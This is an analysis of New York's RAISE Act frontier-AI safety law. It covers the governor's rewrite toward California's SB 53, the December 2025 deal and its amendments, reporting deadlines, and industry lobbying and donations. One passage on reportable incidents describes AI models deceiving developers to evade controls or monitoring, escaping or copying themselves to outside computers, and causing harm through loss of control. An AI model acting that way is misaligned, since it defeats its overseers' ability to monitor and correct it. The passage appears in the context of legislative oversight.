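After Newsom signed a law in the industry's home state, Hochul could no longer easily claim that such a law would drive the industry away. But California's law also weakened the sponsors' position. It required large developers to publish safety frameworks, which New Yorkers could read too, so Hochul had less to lose by refusing a strict bill.

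In the bargaining model, if California's law already gives New York the equivalent of a law at 2, a governor whose ideal is 3 will sign nothing above 4, when she would otherwise have signed anything up to 6. The sponsors may have made this worse by stressing how alike the two laws were. That reassured Hochul that their bill was reasonable, but it also made it harder to explain why New York needed the release ban.

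In early October, insiders told Transformer that they thought Hochul was unlikely to veto the bill outright, especially after SB 53, but feared she would weaken it.

The industry also warned of a patchwork of state rules. Bores agreed that 50 permanent sets of rules would be bad, and told Tech Brew he would consider it a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years. He expected states to try out rules that Congress could later adopt. He said New York had passed 774 laws in 2023 and Congress 27, so a state could correct its mistakes sooner. This is a good reason for states to act before Congress, but a weaker reason for New York to adopt different rules from California's for the same companies within months.

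### The campaign for a signature

The sponsors had support from labour groups, some start-ups and investors, and AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, who had also endorsed SB 1047. These endorsements helped the sponsors counter the charge that legislators did not understand the technology, as did Bores's master's degree in computer science.

They could also point to a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the bill. Transformer reported that figure without saying who had commissioned the poll or how it had worded the question, so the figure is hard to interpret. Most people would probably agree that AI companies should have a safety plan, but fewer might support a particular penalty or a ban on releases after hearing the case against it. Hochul could have learned little from even a carefully worded poll about how many voters would hold a veto against her, and less about how many would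 notice an amendment.

In December, the bill's supporters urged Hochul to sign it without changes. More than 150 parents asked her to do so, according to a report in The Verge quoted in The Tech Oversight Project's *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push for Gov. Hochul* (2025). Two students made a similar appeal in the Buffalo News, asking why AI companies should not face rules when students do. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, also asked her to sign the bill as passed.

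Bores had been more flexible in his November interview with Tech Brew, calling chapter amendments a normal part of New York's process and saying he expected formal talks to begin soon. The parents could demand the whole bill because they did not have to negotiate with Hochul. Their demand helped the sponsors, who could tell her staff that large cuts would anger people outside the Capitol. But the parents sent their letter on 12 December, three days after the Legislature had delivered the bill to Hochul, so she had little time to feel that pressure.

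## Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act and the December agreement

In the second week of December 2025, Hochul proposed replacing the entire RAISE Act with the text of California's SB 53. Bores and Gounardes refused a plain copy, and for several days a veto looked likely. On 19 December she signed the bill after they agreed on a text that was still mostly California's but required faster incident reports, set higher fines for repeat violations and created a new state office.

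### Ten days in December

Hochul called up the bill on Monday 8 December and had until 19 December to decide, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*. A source told Axios that the ten-day period started on Tuesday 9 December, when she sent legislators her redline. Sundays do not count, so a Tuesday start would put the deadline on Saturday 20 December, which is probably why Lapowsky gave that date in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Hochul may have asked for the bill on Monday and received it on Tuesday.

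The redline replaced the whole bill with wording taken almost verbatim from SB 53. People who had reviewed it told Lapowsky that it went further than the trade group Tech:NYC had wanted. In earlier talks with lawmakers, the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. Tech:NYC declined to comment, but its public position was still that New York should match California.

At first Hochul's office showed little interest in a compromise. One of Lapowsky's sources summed up its message as "Take it or leave it." Three people told Route Fifty that neither side would budge, that legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of California's law, and that a veto was likely if the redline was Hochul's final offer. MultiState also wrote that she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless the sponsors accepted California's text.

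These accounts come from anonymous sources, some of whom probably wanted Hochul to look inflexible, but she did not dispute them. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, would not discuss the changes or a possible veto, and said only that New York was leading with "common-sense laws" in the absence of federal leadership. Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, compared it to "putting seatbelts in a Lamborghini" but also would not comment on the talks.

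On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directs federal agencies to challenge laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported that the government could sue states or cut their broadband funding. Republicans had just failed to put a ban on state AI rules into the annual defence bill, so the order let the administration act without Congress. Two New York lawyers, Berman and Oberfield, considered it an open question whether such lawsuits would succeed (*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025).

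The order gave Hochul reasons to bring the bill closer to California's law rather than veto it. One likely argument in court was that a state with its own unusual standard in effect dictates how a developer manages its models everywhere. A New York law that closely matched California's would be less vulnerable to that argument. A veto a few days after the order would also have looked like giving in to Trump, which a Democratic governor seeking re-election in 2026 had good reason to avoid.

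The talks began to progress in the week of 15 December. Bores said he, Gounardes and Hochul negotiated that week, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) credits legislative leaders with strengthening her proposal. Neither outlet reported who offered which change. The two sides agreed on a revised bill on Friday 19 December, Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported, and Hochul signed the original the same day.

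The sponsors' announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), described the agreed version as if it were the law Hochul had just signed. It did not mention that the Legislature still had to pass the agreed version, or that the sponsors had given up the release ban. The agreed text did not appear until 6 January, so for 18 days outsiders could read only the bill it would replace. Some confused the two versions. Davis Wright Tremaine's first summary, for example, combined the new $1 million fine with the old $100 million spending test, and included a yearly audit that the sponsors had dropped before the June vote.

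### What the sponsors won back

The table compares the bill as passed, the redline, and the chapter amendment, S8828. The texts of the passed bill and the amendment come from the New York State Senate, which published the amendment as *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The middle column relies on reporters who saw the redline or spoke to people who had. "Won" marks what the sponsors gained after receiving the redline.

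| | As passed, June 2025 | Redline, December 2025 | Chapter amendment S8828 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in computing | No special rule | No special rule |
| Releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
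| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner if lives are at imminent risk | **Won:** 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk |
| What triggers a report | Critical harm, or an event that shows an increased risk of it | Mostly actual harm, once the company has established it | Mostly actual harm. **Won:** a reasonable belief that it has occurred is enough |
| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million. **Won:** $3 million for repeat violations |
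| Safety framework | Describe protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk | Describe the company's general approach | **Won:** describe "in detail" how the company "handles" risks |
| Oversight office | None | None reported | **Won:** an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Effective date | 90 days after becoming law | Not reported | 1 January 2027 |

Business groups had objected to a phrase in SB 53 similar to "in detail", and Wiener had removed it. In New York, the attorney general can fine a large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document", so she could use the words "in detail" to argue that a vague framework breaks the law. But the June bill also required appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk. Under S8828, a company could describe weak safeguards in great detail and comply, as long as it followed its own description.

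The higher fine for repeat violations was a small gain for the sponsors. At $3 million, it is a tenth of the maximum in their own bill, which was $30 million. It is also 0.6% of a year's sales for a company with revenue of $500 million, and most companies covered by the law have far more revenue than that.

The new office was a gain for the sponsors, because the June bill had not included one. It can issue rules, and large developers must fund it. They must also file a disclosure statement with it every two years, naming their main owners and the people to contact. Instead of a ban on releasing dangerous models, the sponsors got a ban on large developers operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file.

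Officials also lost powers that the sponsors did not recover. S8828 lets the attorney general seek fines but not injunctions, although it does not change her powers under other laws. It also drops companies' duty to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated, and the state's right to see nearly unredacted frameworks, though the office may consider requiring companies to submit their frameworks.

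The revenue test exempts well-funded companies from the main duties if they have not yet sold anything. City & State pointed out that it also exempts developers in countries like China, because those developers generally earn less. As under SB 53, exempt companies still have some lighter duties but face no fines for neglecting them.

One of Lapowsky's sources complained that dropping the distillation clause "let China off the hook", but this is overstated, because the clause had never covered outsiders who copied a model cheaply. The revenue test probably does more to exempt Chinese developers than the loss of the clause.

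### Hochul's reasons

Hochul gave one objection to the June bill in her approval memorandum, which BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) lists as number 76 of the year. Berman and Oberfield quote her as writing that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had therefore agreed with the Legislature on "certain clarifications".

The objection was partly fair. The June bill did not define "unreasonable" risk or "appropriate" safeguards, and a first mistake could have cost a company $10 million. S8828 instead lists ten subjects that a safety framework must cover, such as cybersecurity, outside evaluators and the company's own use of its models, so a company can check its framework against the list. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) treats the alignment with California as the answer to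 Hochul's concerns.

But Hochul could have asked for definitions instead of removing the release ban. A lack of specificity also does not explain why she wanted a revenue test or lower fines, since $10 million is as specific as $1 million. "Clarifications" doesn't seem the right word for a second bill that repeals and replaces the whole original article. When she described the agreement, Hochul mentioned the frameworks, the 72-hour reports and the new office, but not the release ban, the fines or the revenue test.

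The memorandum and the final text, S8828, also differ on some details. Hochul wrote that the 72-hour period began once a company had determined that an incident had occurred. The sponsors' announcement said a reasonable belief was enough, and S8828 uses that standard. Hochul also wrote that when an outsider had modified a model, the developer could explain in its report what it did not know. S8828 does not mention this, but it lets developers amend their reports and argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

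Hochul gave a better reason in her statement on the signing, saying the law created "a unified benchmark" with California while the federal government lagged behind. Companies operating in both states can prepare one framework and one set of reports. This costs them less, and the public loses nothing if the rules are good. A shared text is also easier to defend against the complaint that states are creating a patchwork of laws. Tech:NYC (2025) praised the law for these reasons.

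Uniformity is a better reason to copy California's definitions than its limits, because a company can follow the stricter of two deadlines without preparing a different framework for each state. Hochul accepted this for incident reports and could have accepted it for stolen weights as well.

### Whether the 72-hour deadline matters

The sponsors presented the 72-hour deadline as one of their main achievements. The San Francisco Public Press argued that the new definition of an incident had removed most of the deadline's value, because companies would usually have to report only after harm had occurred. New York copied the definition's four parts from SB 53, and the deadline is more useful for some of them than for others.

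**Stolen or altered weights.** Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Suppose a developer discovers on 2 March that thieves have copied its weights. On 10 June it learns that somebody has used the stolen model in an attack that injured people, and that nobody else is in immediate danger. The three texts would produce these deadlines:

| Text | Report due | Reason |
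|---|---|---|
| As passed | 5 March | 72 hours after the company discovers the theft |
| Redline | 25 June | 15 days after it learns of the injuries |
| S8828 | 13 June | 72 hours after it learns of the injuries |

The company would report the theft 12 days earlier than under the redline because of the shorter deadline, but 100 days later than under the June bill because of the new definition. If the stolen model never injured anyone, the company would not have to report the theft at all.

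The June bill also covered a theft only if there was "demonstrable evidence" that it had increased the risk of critical harm, so the Public Press was wrong to call the bill's reporting duty unconditional. City & State described the test as a belief that harm was imminent, which would have been harder to meet. For example, a theft by a group known to be seeking biological weapons could increase the risk long before an attack was imminent.

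Gounardes' communications director, Billy Richling, told the Public Press that the sponsors had written the theft clause to close a loophole, because they considered a theft alone enough of a warning sign. The sponsors cannot have been reacting to California's injury requirement, which Wiener added three months after the New York vote, but they knew what they were giving up in the December agreement.

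**Harm from a catastrophic risk** covers a danger that has already come about, such as a weapon made with a model's expert help. S8828 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Officials would usually know about a disaster of that size before the developer reported it, but they might not know that an AI model had contributed. Learning this after three days instead of 15 could help them prevent a second attack. But if the incident still posed an imminent risk to life, the developer would have to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours in either state.

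Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The deadline could help when a single injury is an early sign of a larger problem. A model that copied itself to outside computers without hurting anybody would not count. The June bill could have covered that case as an escape of the weights or as a model acting on its own, if there was evidence of increased risk.

A developer must file a report within 72 hours if a model deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring and the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The duty applies even if nobody has been hurt, so a report can warn the state before harm occurs. Developers don't have to report deception that appears during a test designed to provoke it. That exception is sensible, since developers might otherwise run fewer tests, but such tests are also where they are most likely to notice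 the behaviour.

The duty to give this early warning is narrower than the Public Press suggested. It reported that companies must give advance notice of incidents that pose a catastrophic risk, which it defined as an event caused by rogue AI. The actual definition of catastrophic risk also includes help for people making weapons, but a developer that finds its model can give such help does not have to report an incident unless the model has also deceived the developer.

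The reasonable-belief test can require earlier reporting under all four parts. A company may need weeks to prove that its model caused an injury, and under the redline it could have waited until it was sure. Under S8828, the 72 hours begin when the company has enough facts to believe that its model caused the injury. This makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an investigation, but a theft that causes no injuries still doesn't count as an incident.

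### The strongest law, or a copy of California's

On the day of the signing, Gounardes told City & State that "we have passed now the strongest law in the country". The San Francisco Public Press concluded a few weeks later that New York's law and California's were nearly indistinguishable in their effect. It found that the industry-friendly provisions taken from SB 53 were about 95% the same as California's text.

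That figure covers only the provisions New York borrowed, so it leaves out the new office, the disclosure statements and the fees, which have no equivalent in SB 53. Matching text is also a poor measure of a law's strength. Replacing 15 days with 72 hours changes only a few words, while copying the definition of an incident, which took 12 lines by the Public Press's count, removed most of the early warnings. New York's law could match 95% of California's wording and still be stricter, as it is on several points.

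Besides the changes in the table, New York requires its office to consider sending incident reports to the attorney general. The office can also add reporting requirements by rule, which could strengthen the law without another vote in the Legislature. But the examples in S8828 mostly concern plans, frameworks and information after an incident. A company could challenge a rule that required it to report every theft of model weights, because the Legislature had chosen a narrower definition. The office also reports to the superintendent of financial services, so a governor who disliked a new rule could discourage it.

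California's law protects whistleblowers more strongly than New York's. Hochul started from California's text, but S8828 leaves out SB 53's protections for safety staff. The sponsors had already dropped their own whistleblower clause in the spring. An employee who reports a lawful but dangerous decision may therefore be better protected in California than in New York. The sponsors did not mention this when they listed what their law adds to California's.

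Lawyers also disagreed about how far the New York law goes. Berman and Oberfield judged that it does not extend substantively beyond SB 53. The law firm Wiley, in a summary republished by Mondaq (2026), wrote that some provisions, including the 72-hour deadline, were "a marked departure" from California's law and created another state standard. Both views are reasonable, because the New York law adds a regulator, more filings and a much shorter deadline, but companies can release the same models in New York as in California.

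The sponsors' claim is therefore defensible, mainly because New York was only the second state to regulate the most advanced models in this way, so there was little to compare their law with. Bores told the New York Editorial Board in May 2026 that the law "doesn't go far enough" (*Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress*, 2026). He still called it the strongest AI safety law in the country, but added, "I'm embarrassed by that fact on behalf of the country." He acknowledged that the redline had significantly watered down the bill, and that the final law was weaker than both the bill the Legislature had passed and his own earlier drafts.

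Andrews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the final law. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, still wanted a federal standard but called the combination of the two state laws "a big step in the right direction". This support suggests that the extra duties are only a small burden on the large developers, though a company can also support a law because it wants its competitors to follow the same rules. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, praised both states but called their laws a starting point.

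### Why the sponsors refused a copy and then accepted most of it

A plain copy of SB 53 would have given New Yorkers very little, because large developers already had to follow California's law. Lapowsky explained that the main difference would have been that New York's attorney general could also punish violations. One of her sources saw little difference between signing the redline and vetoing the bill.

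This made Hochul's veto threat weaker than usual. In the bargaining model, a sponsor accepts a poor offer because a veto would leave no law, but here a veto would have left the sponsors with almost the same rules as the redline. They had no reason to give up the release ban in exchange for a copy of those rules.

A copy of SB 53 might even have left the RAISE Act's sponsors worse off than a veto. Some people were already proposing SB 53 as the basis for a national standard, and one of Lapowsky's sources worried that a law meant as a floor would become a ceiling. If New York had adopted the same text, the industry could have told every other state that the question was settled. After the signing, Bores said the deal had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". He valued even modest additions because they gave other legislators a precedent for going further.

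Hochul had reasons to avoid a veto. Vetoing the bill a few days after Trump's order would have meant rejecting rules similar to those Newsom had signed. She also had room to make concessions, if Lapowsky's sources were right that the redline went beyond what the local technology lobby wanted. The four main gains did not require her to abandon California's approach. Most made a duty borrowed from California somewhat stricter, and the office gave her administration more control.

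The sponsors could not push Hochul much further. If she had vetoed the bill, they would have lost the 72-hour deadline and the office as well as the release ban. They would have needed a new bill in 2026 and her signature on it, while the federal government was trying to stop state AI laws altogether. Legislators were out of session, and they do not override vetoes in practice. Leading the Future was also attacking Bores's campaign for Congress over the bill, and a veto would have let it claim a victory.

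The Public Press counted 73 letters in favour of the bill among the 79 that legislators received. This support did little to limit Hochul's ability to rewrite the bill and still announce that she had signed it.

In January, Gounardes told the Public Press that the governor's office had insisted on following California and that the sponsors had failed to persuade it otherwise. He was happy with the outcome but planned to return to the provisions he had lost. He cited his earlier laws on social media and children's online safety as evidence that he could win such fights. Those laws show that he can persist, but they don't show that Hochul had become more willing to sign a release ban.

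### The amendment arrives after the deadline

Lawmakers introduced the Assembly version of the amendment, A9449, on 6 January 2026, the day before the new session began. The matching Senate bill, S8828, went to the Rules Committee on 8 January. The dates of its passage come from BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026):

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 January | The Senate passes S8828 |
| 25 February | The Assembly takes up S8828 in place of its own version |
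| 11 March | The Assembly passes it |
| 20 March | The Legislature delivers it to Hochul |
| 27 March | Hochul signs it as chapter 96 of the year's laws |

The original law was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after Hochul signed it. The Public Press had warned in January that the stricter original text would take effect unless she signed the amendment before then. The Legislature sent her the amendment a day late, and she signed it a week after that.

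The original RAISE Act appears to have been in force for eight days, from 19 March until Hochul signed the amendment, S8828, on 27 March. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. S8828 moved the start date to 1 January 2027 as soon as she signed it, but it included no rule for violations during the eight days. A court might have had to decide whether the state could still punish one. The attorney general is not known to have tried to enforce the law in that period.

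The postponement was itself a concession, because neither the original duties nor the new ones apply in New York until 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the delay gives developers more time to prepare. California's law had already taken effect by then, so large developers had some rules to follow, but New York's shorter reporting deadline would not apply for another nine months.

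In theory, the March date gave the sponsors some leverage. They could have held back the amendment, let their original bill take effect and asked Hochul for a better deal. She would then have needed the Legislature's help to remove the release ban.

The sponsors do not seem to have tried this. Richling told the Public Press that if the Legislature missed the date, its members were "not doing our jobs correctly". Both chambers passed the amendment eight days before the deadline. Using the date as a threat would have broken the agreement that secured Hochul's signature, and she would have hundreds of other bills to decide on later that year. She also signed the amendment a week after the original law's start date, so she does not appear to have feared that anyone would use the date against her.

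## What the governors stood to gain from the tech industry

Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he and Bores felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" (venture capital firms) while they negotiated the chapter amendment. In the bargaining model, such pressure gives the governor more to lose by signing a strict law. Newsom's concerns were mostly his state's economy and his hopes for higher office, while Hochul had an election to win in 2026.

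### Newsom's budget, friends and ambitions

California taxes the profit from selling shares as ordinary income. When tech shares rise, founders and employees sell some and the state collects far more tax. Much of that revenue disappears when shares fall. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort (2024)*, an article written just after the veto of SB 1047, links this cycle to the state's recent swing from an enormous surplus to a large deficit. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, thought Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill that the tech industry had organised against.

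While Wiener was negotiating SB 53, OpenAI reminded Newsom of the revenue AI brought the state. In a letter to Newsom dated 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) wrote that AI was "adding billions of dollars of revenue to the budget". The figure comes from OpenAI's own economic report, so it deserves some caution.

Protecting tax revenue is part of a governor's job, since the money pays for schools and health care. SB 1047 did not clearly threaten that revenue. It applied to developers wherever they were based, so a company could not have avoided the bill's requirements by moving to Texas. But Newsom seems to have worried more about California's general reputation than about any single law. In September 2024 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce and a close friend, that signing "the wrong bills" over a few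 years could badly damage the state's competitive position.

Newsom also had partnerships with AI companies to maintain. In August 2024 California announced a voluntary agreement with the chip maker Nvidia to train students, college staff and developers. A year later, while SB 53 was in the Assembly, he announced training agreements with Google, Adobe, IBM and Microsoft. The agreements gave him good news to present, but no company is known to have made its help conditional on what happened to a bill.

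#### Donors and former aides

Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor and Democratic donor, opposed SB 1047 and praised the veto. Follow the Crypto's page on his political giving, *Ron Conway*, lists a $100,000 contribution to Newsom's joint fundraising committee on 18 June 2025. That was the day after the working group published its final report and three months before Newsom signed SB 53.

The date probably means little. Conway gave more than $2 million in 2025 to a group that supports House Democrats, so giving $100,000 to a prominent Democrat was not unusual for him. He had also supported Wiener, who went on to write the bill that Conway fought, so his backing evidently did not determine how a politician would treat an AI bill.

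Several people close to Newsom worked for the bill's opponents. Andreessen Horowitz hired the lobbyist Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, according to *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a Transformer opinion piece on the veto. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom’s friendship with lobbyist who threw French Laundry party brings questions* (2020) reported that Kinney was already advising Newsom while companies paid him to influence the governor and his staff.

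OpenAI hired even more of Newsom's circle. A blog post summarising a Politico investigation, *Sam Altman Quietly Taps Top Democrat Operatives To Help ChatGPT Plot For-Profit (2025)*, names Newsom's first chief of staff, Ann O'Leary, as an outside lawyer for the company. It also names as advisers Peter Ragone, who had informally advised Governor Newsom, and the campaign consultants Brian Brokaw and Dan Newman. Laphonza Butler, whom Newsom had appointed to the US Senate, was another adviser.

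Most of these people were helping with OpenAI's plan to restructure its business, which needed approval from the state attorney general, not Newsom. O'Leary became OpenAI's vice president of global policy in January 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* (2026). By then SB 53 was already law. The hires show that OpenAI could easily reach Newsom, but they don't show what it asked him for or whether he agreed.

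Lehane claimed in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (May 2026) that such access worked, saying OpenAI had particular success in shaping the California and New York laws through their governors. He said both governors were sensitive to how an overly strict law could hurt their states' share of the AI economy. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, called any suggestion that one stakeholder had engineered his decisions false and "a slap in the face" to the many people who worked on the laws.

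As a lobbyist, Lehane has good reason to exaggerate his influence, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, who fought OpenAI over these bills, also believes the company helped weaken them.

Comparing Lehane's August letter with SB 53 provides a partial check. Lehane mainly asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, so it could have satisfied most of California's law without doing anything more. SB 53 contains no such general exemption. Lehane also asked California to spare smaller developers. Wiener raised the bill's revenue threshold to $500 million 25 days after the letter, but Lehane had not proposed a figure, and OpenAI was far too large to benefit.

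#### The presidency

Newsom could not run for a third term as governor, and many people expected him to run for president. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, said after the veto that angering tech donors would be "a scary thing" for anyone considering such a campaign. She was speaking for the losing side, but donors matter more in a presidential primary than in a governor's last two years.

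Newsom's ambition also gave him a reason to sign a frontier AI bill. A second veto would have left him with no law on frontier models to show voters who worry about AI. With SB 53 in force, he could boast in January 2026 of a national template that New York had copied, partly because the law's requirements were light enough for another governor and most of the industry to accept.

### Hochul's campaign and its fundraisers

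Hochul had also made AI part of her economic plans for the state. In 2025 she announced a supercomputer centre at the University at Buffalo, the home of Empire AI. Empire AI is a consortium of New York universities that share publicly funded computing power. LittleSis (2026), a research group that tracks the influence of wealthy donors, also notes her earlier enthusiasm for a Tesla supercomputer in Buffalo that was never built. But Empire AI serves academic researchers, so a quarrel with OpenAI or Andreessen Horowitz would hardly have endangered it. New York's budget also depends more on Wall Street than on AI companies.

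Hochul's more immediate concern was re-election. At the start of 2026 she had one Democratic challenger and would face a Republican in November, probably Bruce Blakeman, the Nassau County executive. City & State (2026) put her campaign fund at $20 million. She had raised $21.6 million in the last months of 2021, before the state lowered its limits on donations. Between July and January she raised $5.4 million, according to New York Focus' *As She Raises Millions, Hochul Isn’t Saying Who She’s Meeting With* (2026). A Siena poll gave her a 20-point lead over Blakeman, so she did not urgently need money.

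Both sides of the RAISE Act fight raised money for Hochul. On 3 October 2025, while she was still deciding on his bill, Bores hosted a fundraiser for her at a Manhattan restaurant with Jack O'Donnell, a lobbyist from Buffalo. AI experts and software engineers attended, and the event brought in nearly $250,000, according to a New York Times report cited by the Public Press. Within days, Transformer published Bores's complaint about the money his opponents were spending to kill the bill. Their campaign was much larger than his fundraiser.

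Hochul later travelled to San Francisco to raise money with help from Conway and Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, the Public Press reported, citing the Times. Dayen wrote in December that Conway and Tech:NYC had both recently held fundraisers for her. Conway had opposed the RAISE Act for months, and the Brennan Center, a policy institute, names him as a supporter of Leading the Future. Neither the Public Press nor Dayen reported how much he and Samuels raised.

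Some of Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul had delayed acting on the bill for months to raise money from both sides. The fundraisers fit that theory, but she routinely leaves contested bills until December, including many that don't interest wealthy donors.

### What the campaign filings show

LittleSis found at least $270,500 from 27 technology donors in Hochul's campaign filing for 12 July 2025 to 11 January 2026, including $202,000 from 17 donors with ties to AI. Its totals are slightly unreliable, because it names 19 donors with ties to AI, who gave $220,000 in total. This table groups all the technology donors it names.

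| Donors | Total |
|---|---|
| 14 individuals, mostly in AI safety or effective altruism | $195,000 |
| Two Google employees, including Kent Walker | $18,000 |
| Chris Lehane and Ann O'Leary of OpenAI | $10,000 |
| Brad Smith, president of Microsoft | $7,500 |
| Meta | $5,000 |
| Three smaller AI and data centre businesses or their executives | $15,000 |

Most of the identified money probably came from people who wanted a strong bill. LittleSis describes it as money from the AI industry, which could suggest that AI companies were paying for a weaker one. The donors include Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, and Evan Hubinger, who tests the safety of Anthropic's models. The filing does not show why they gave or at which event, but their backgrounds and the sum are consistent with the dinner that Bores co-hosted.

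The largest companies and their staff gave a total of $40,500. OpenAI itself gave nothing, which matches its statement in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it has not donated to any candidate and that its employees give in a personal capacity. O'Leary probably donated before she joined the company, since her law firm announced the move two days after the filing period ended.

LittleSis does not mention Conway or Samuels. That does not disprove the reports about their fundraising, because LittleSis leaves out some donors and a host mainly raises money from other people. A New York campaign has to identify a host only if that person pays for part of the event. New York Focus found lobbyists and gambling companies among the hosts who had paid, but did not mention Conway.

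Hochul could have made the hosts easier to identify by accepting public matching funds. *Hochul Avoids Campaign Matching Funds — and a Fundraiser Disclosure Rule* (Bragg and Garber, 2026) reports that candidates who take the funds must tell a state board who hosted each fundraiser and what it raised. She declined them in early 2026, saying the state could spend the money on making life more affordable. It is unclear whether the rule would have covered the autumn events. Her office has also refused records requests for the hosts' names, although the state's advisory body on open records says the names should be public.

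The Public Press also reported that Leading the Future donated to Hochul's campaign. This is probably a mistake, because Leading the Future is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give directly to candidates. The Public Press may have confused this with Conway's fundraising.

The tech industry gave about 5% of what Hochul raised in the period, less than real estate, entertainment or finance. But even a modest sum can coincide with a favour. LittleSis points out that Hochul raised more than $243,000 from Broadway producers and then proposed $150 million more for a theatre tax credit. The guests at the October dinner gave about as much as the producers, yet two months later she proposed deleting the whole bill they had come to support.

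### The attack advertisement

Leading the Future announced on 17 November that it would oppose Bores's run for Congress, accusing him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation", according to Newsio's *AI industry backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). It ran its first attack advertisement through an affiliate, Think Big, in the second week of December, claiming that the RAISE Act "hands AI to state regulators" and would cost New York jobs. Hochul sent legislators her redline the same week.

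Lapowsky suggested that the group may also have wanted to influence Hochul, since the congressional primary was still six months away. One of Lapowsky's unnamed sources said of Hochul, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Bores told Rolling Stone, in remarks quoted by Fox News, that he saw the campaign as "a message to the governor" that she might be the next target.

The group had the money to carry out such a threat. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that the group and its affiliates began 2026 with $49.6 million, more than twice what Hochul had, and that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $12.5 million. Hochul had also seen outside money help her Republican opponent, Lee Zeldin, in 2022.

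But the source had read the redline and was guessing at Hochul's motives, not repeating something she or her staff had said. The advertisement is unlikely to have caused the redline, because her staff would have had only a day or two to rewrite the bill in response. The November announcement would have given them more time, but fear of Leading the Future fits less well with what Hochul did next. The week after the advertisement appeared, she agreed to the 72-hour deadline, the higher fine for repeat violations and the new office, which she would have had reason to refuse if that fear had been her main motive.

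Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions" and that Hochul judges every bill on its merits. Most governors would say this whether or not it was true. Devoe's statement also doesn't address the source's claim, because a super PAC's threat to spend against a governor is not a donation to her.

Leading the Future opposed the original bill but accepted the amended one, according to Newsday. It kept attacking Bores, the bill's sponsor, even after the amendments weakened the bill.

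### Whether money explains the outcomes

The best evidence of industry influence on Hochul is that her redline closely matched the companies' requests. Axios reported that AI companies had been urging her to bring the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, and Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like it. She then proposed SB 53 almost word for word. But SB 53 was the only state law of its kind, so any governor looking for a tested text would have copied it.

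The redline also reportedly went further than Tech:NYC had asked, since the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording. If Hochul had been repaying Samuels for a fundraiser, she could have kept that wording and given up less of the bill. She may instead have been listening to the large developers, or starting negotiations by asking for more than she expected to get.

Hochul's stated reason was that the two states should have one set of rules. Samuels also argued that matching California's rules would "help create a de facto national standard", as Fox News reported. OpenAI wants this too. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, urges states to pass laws that "mirror one another" until Congress acts. Hochul may have believed in uniform rules and also have come to that belief because companies kept arguing for them. The public record doesn't show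 whether they persuaded her.

The threat of federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, fits the timing nearly as well. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws two days after the redline, but he had said that week that he would sign one, and a bill that matched California's looked safer. But Hochul moved away from California's text after the order, when the legal danger had become more concrete, so she cannot have considered an exact match essential.

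Hochul's complaint about vague drafting might explain why the release ban was removed, but it doesn't explain the lower fines or the revenue test. The industry had more reason to want those two changes than someone who only wanted clearer wording.

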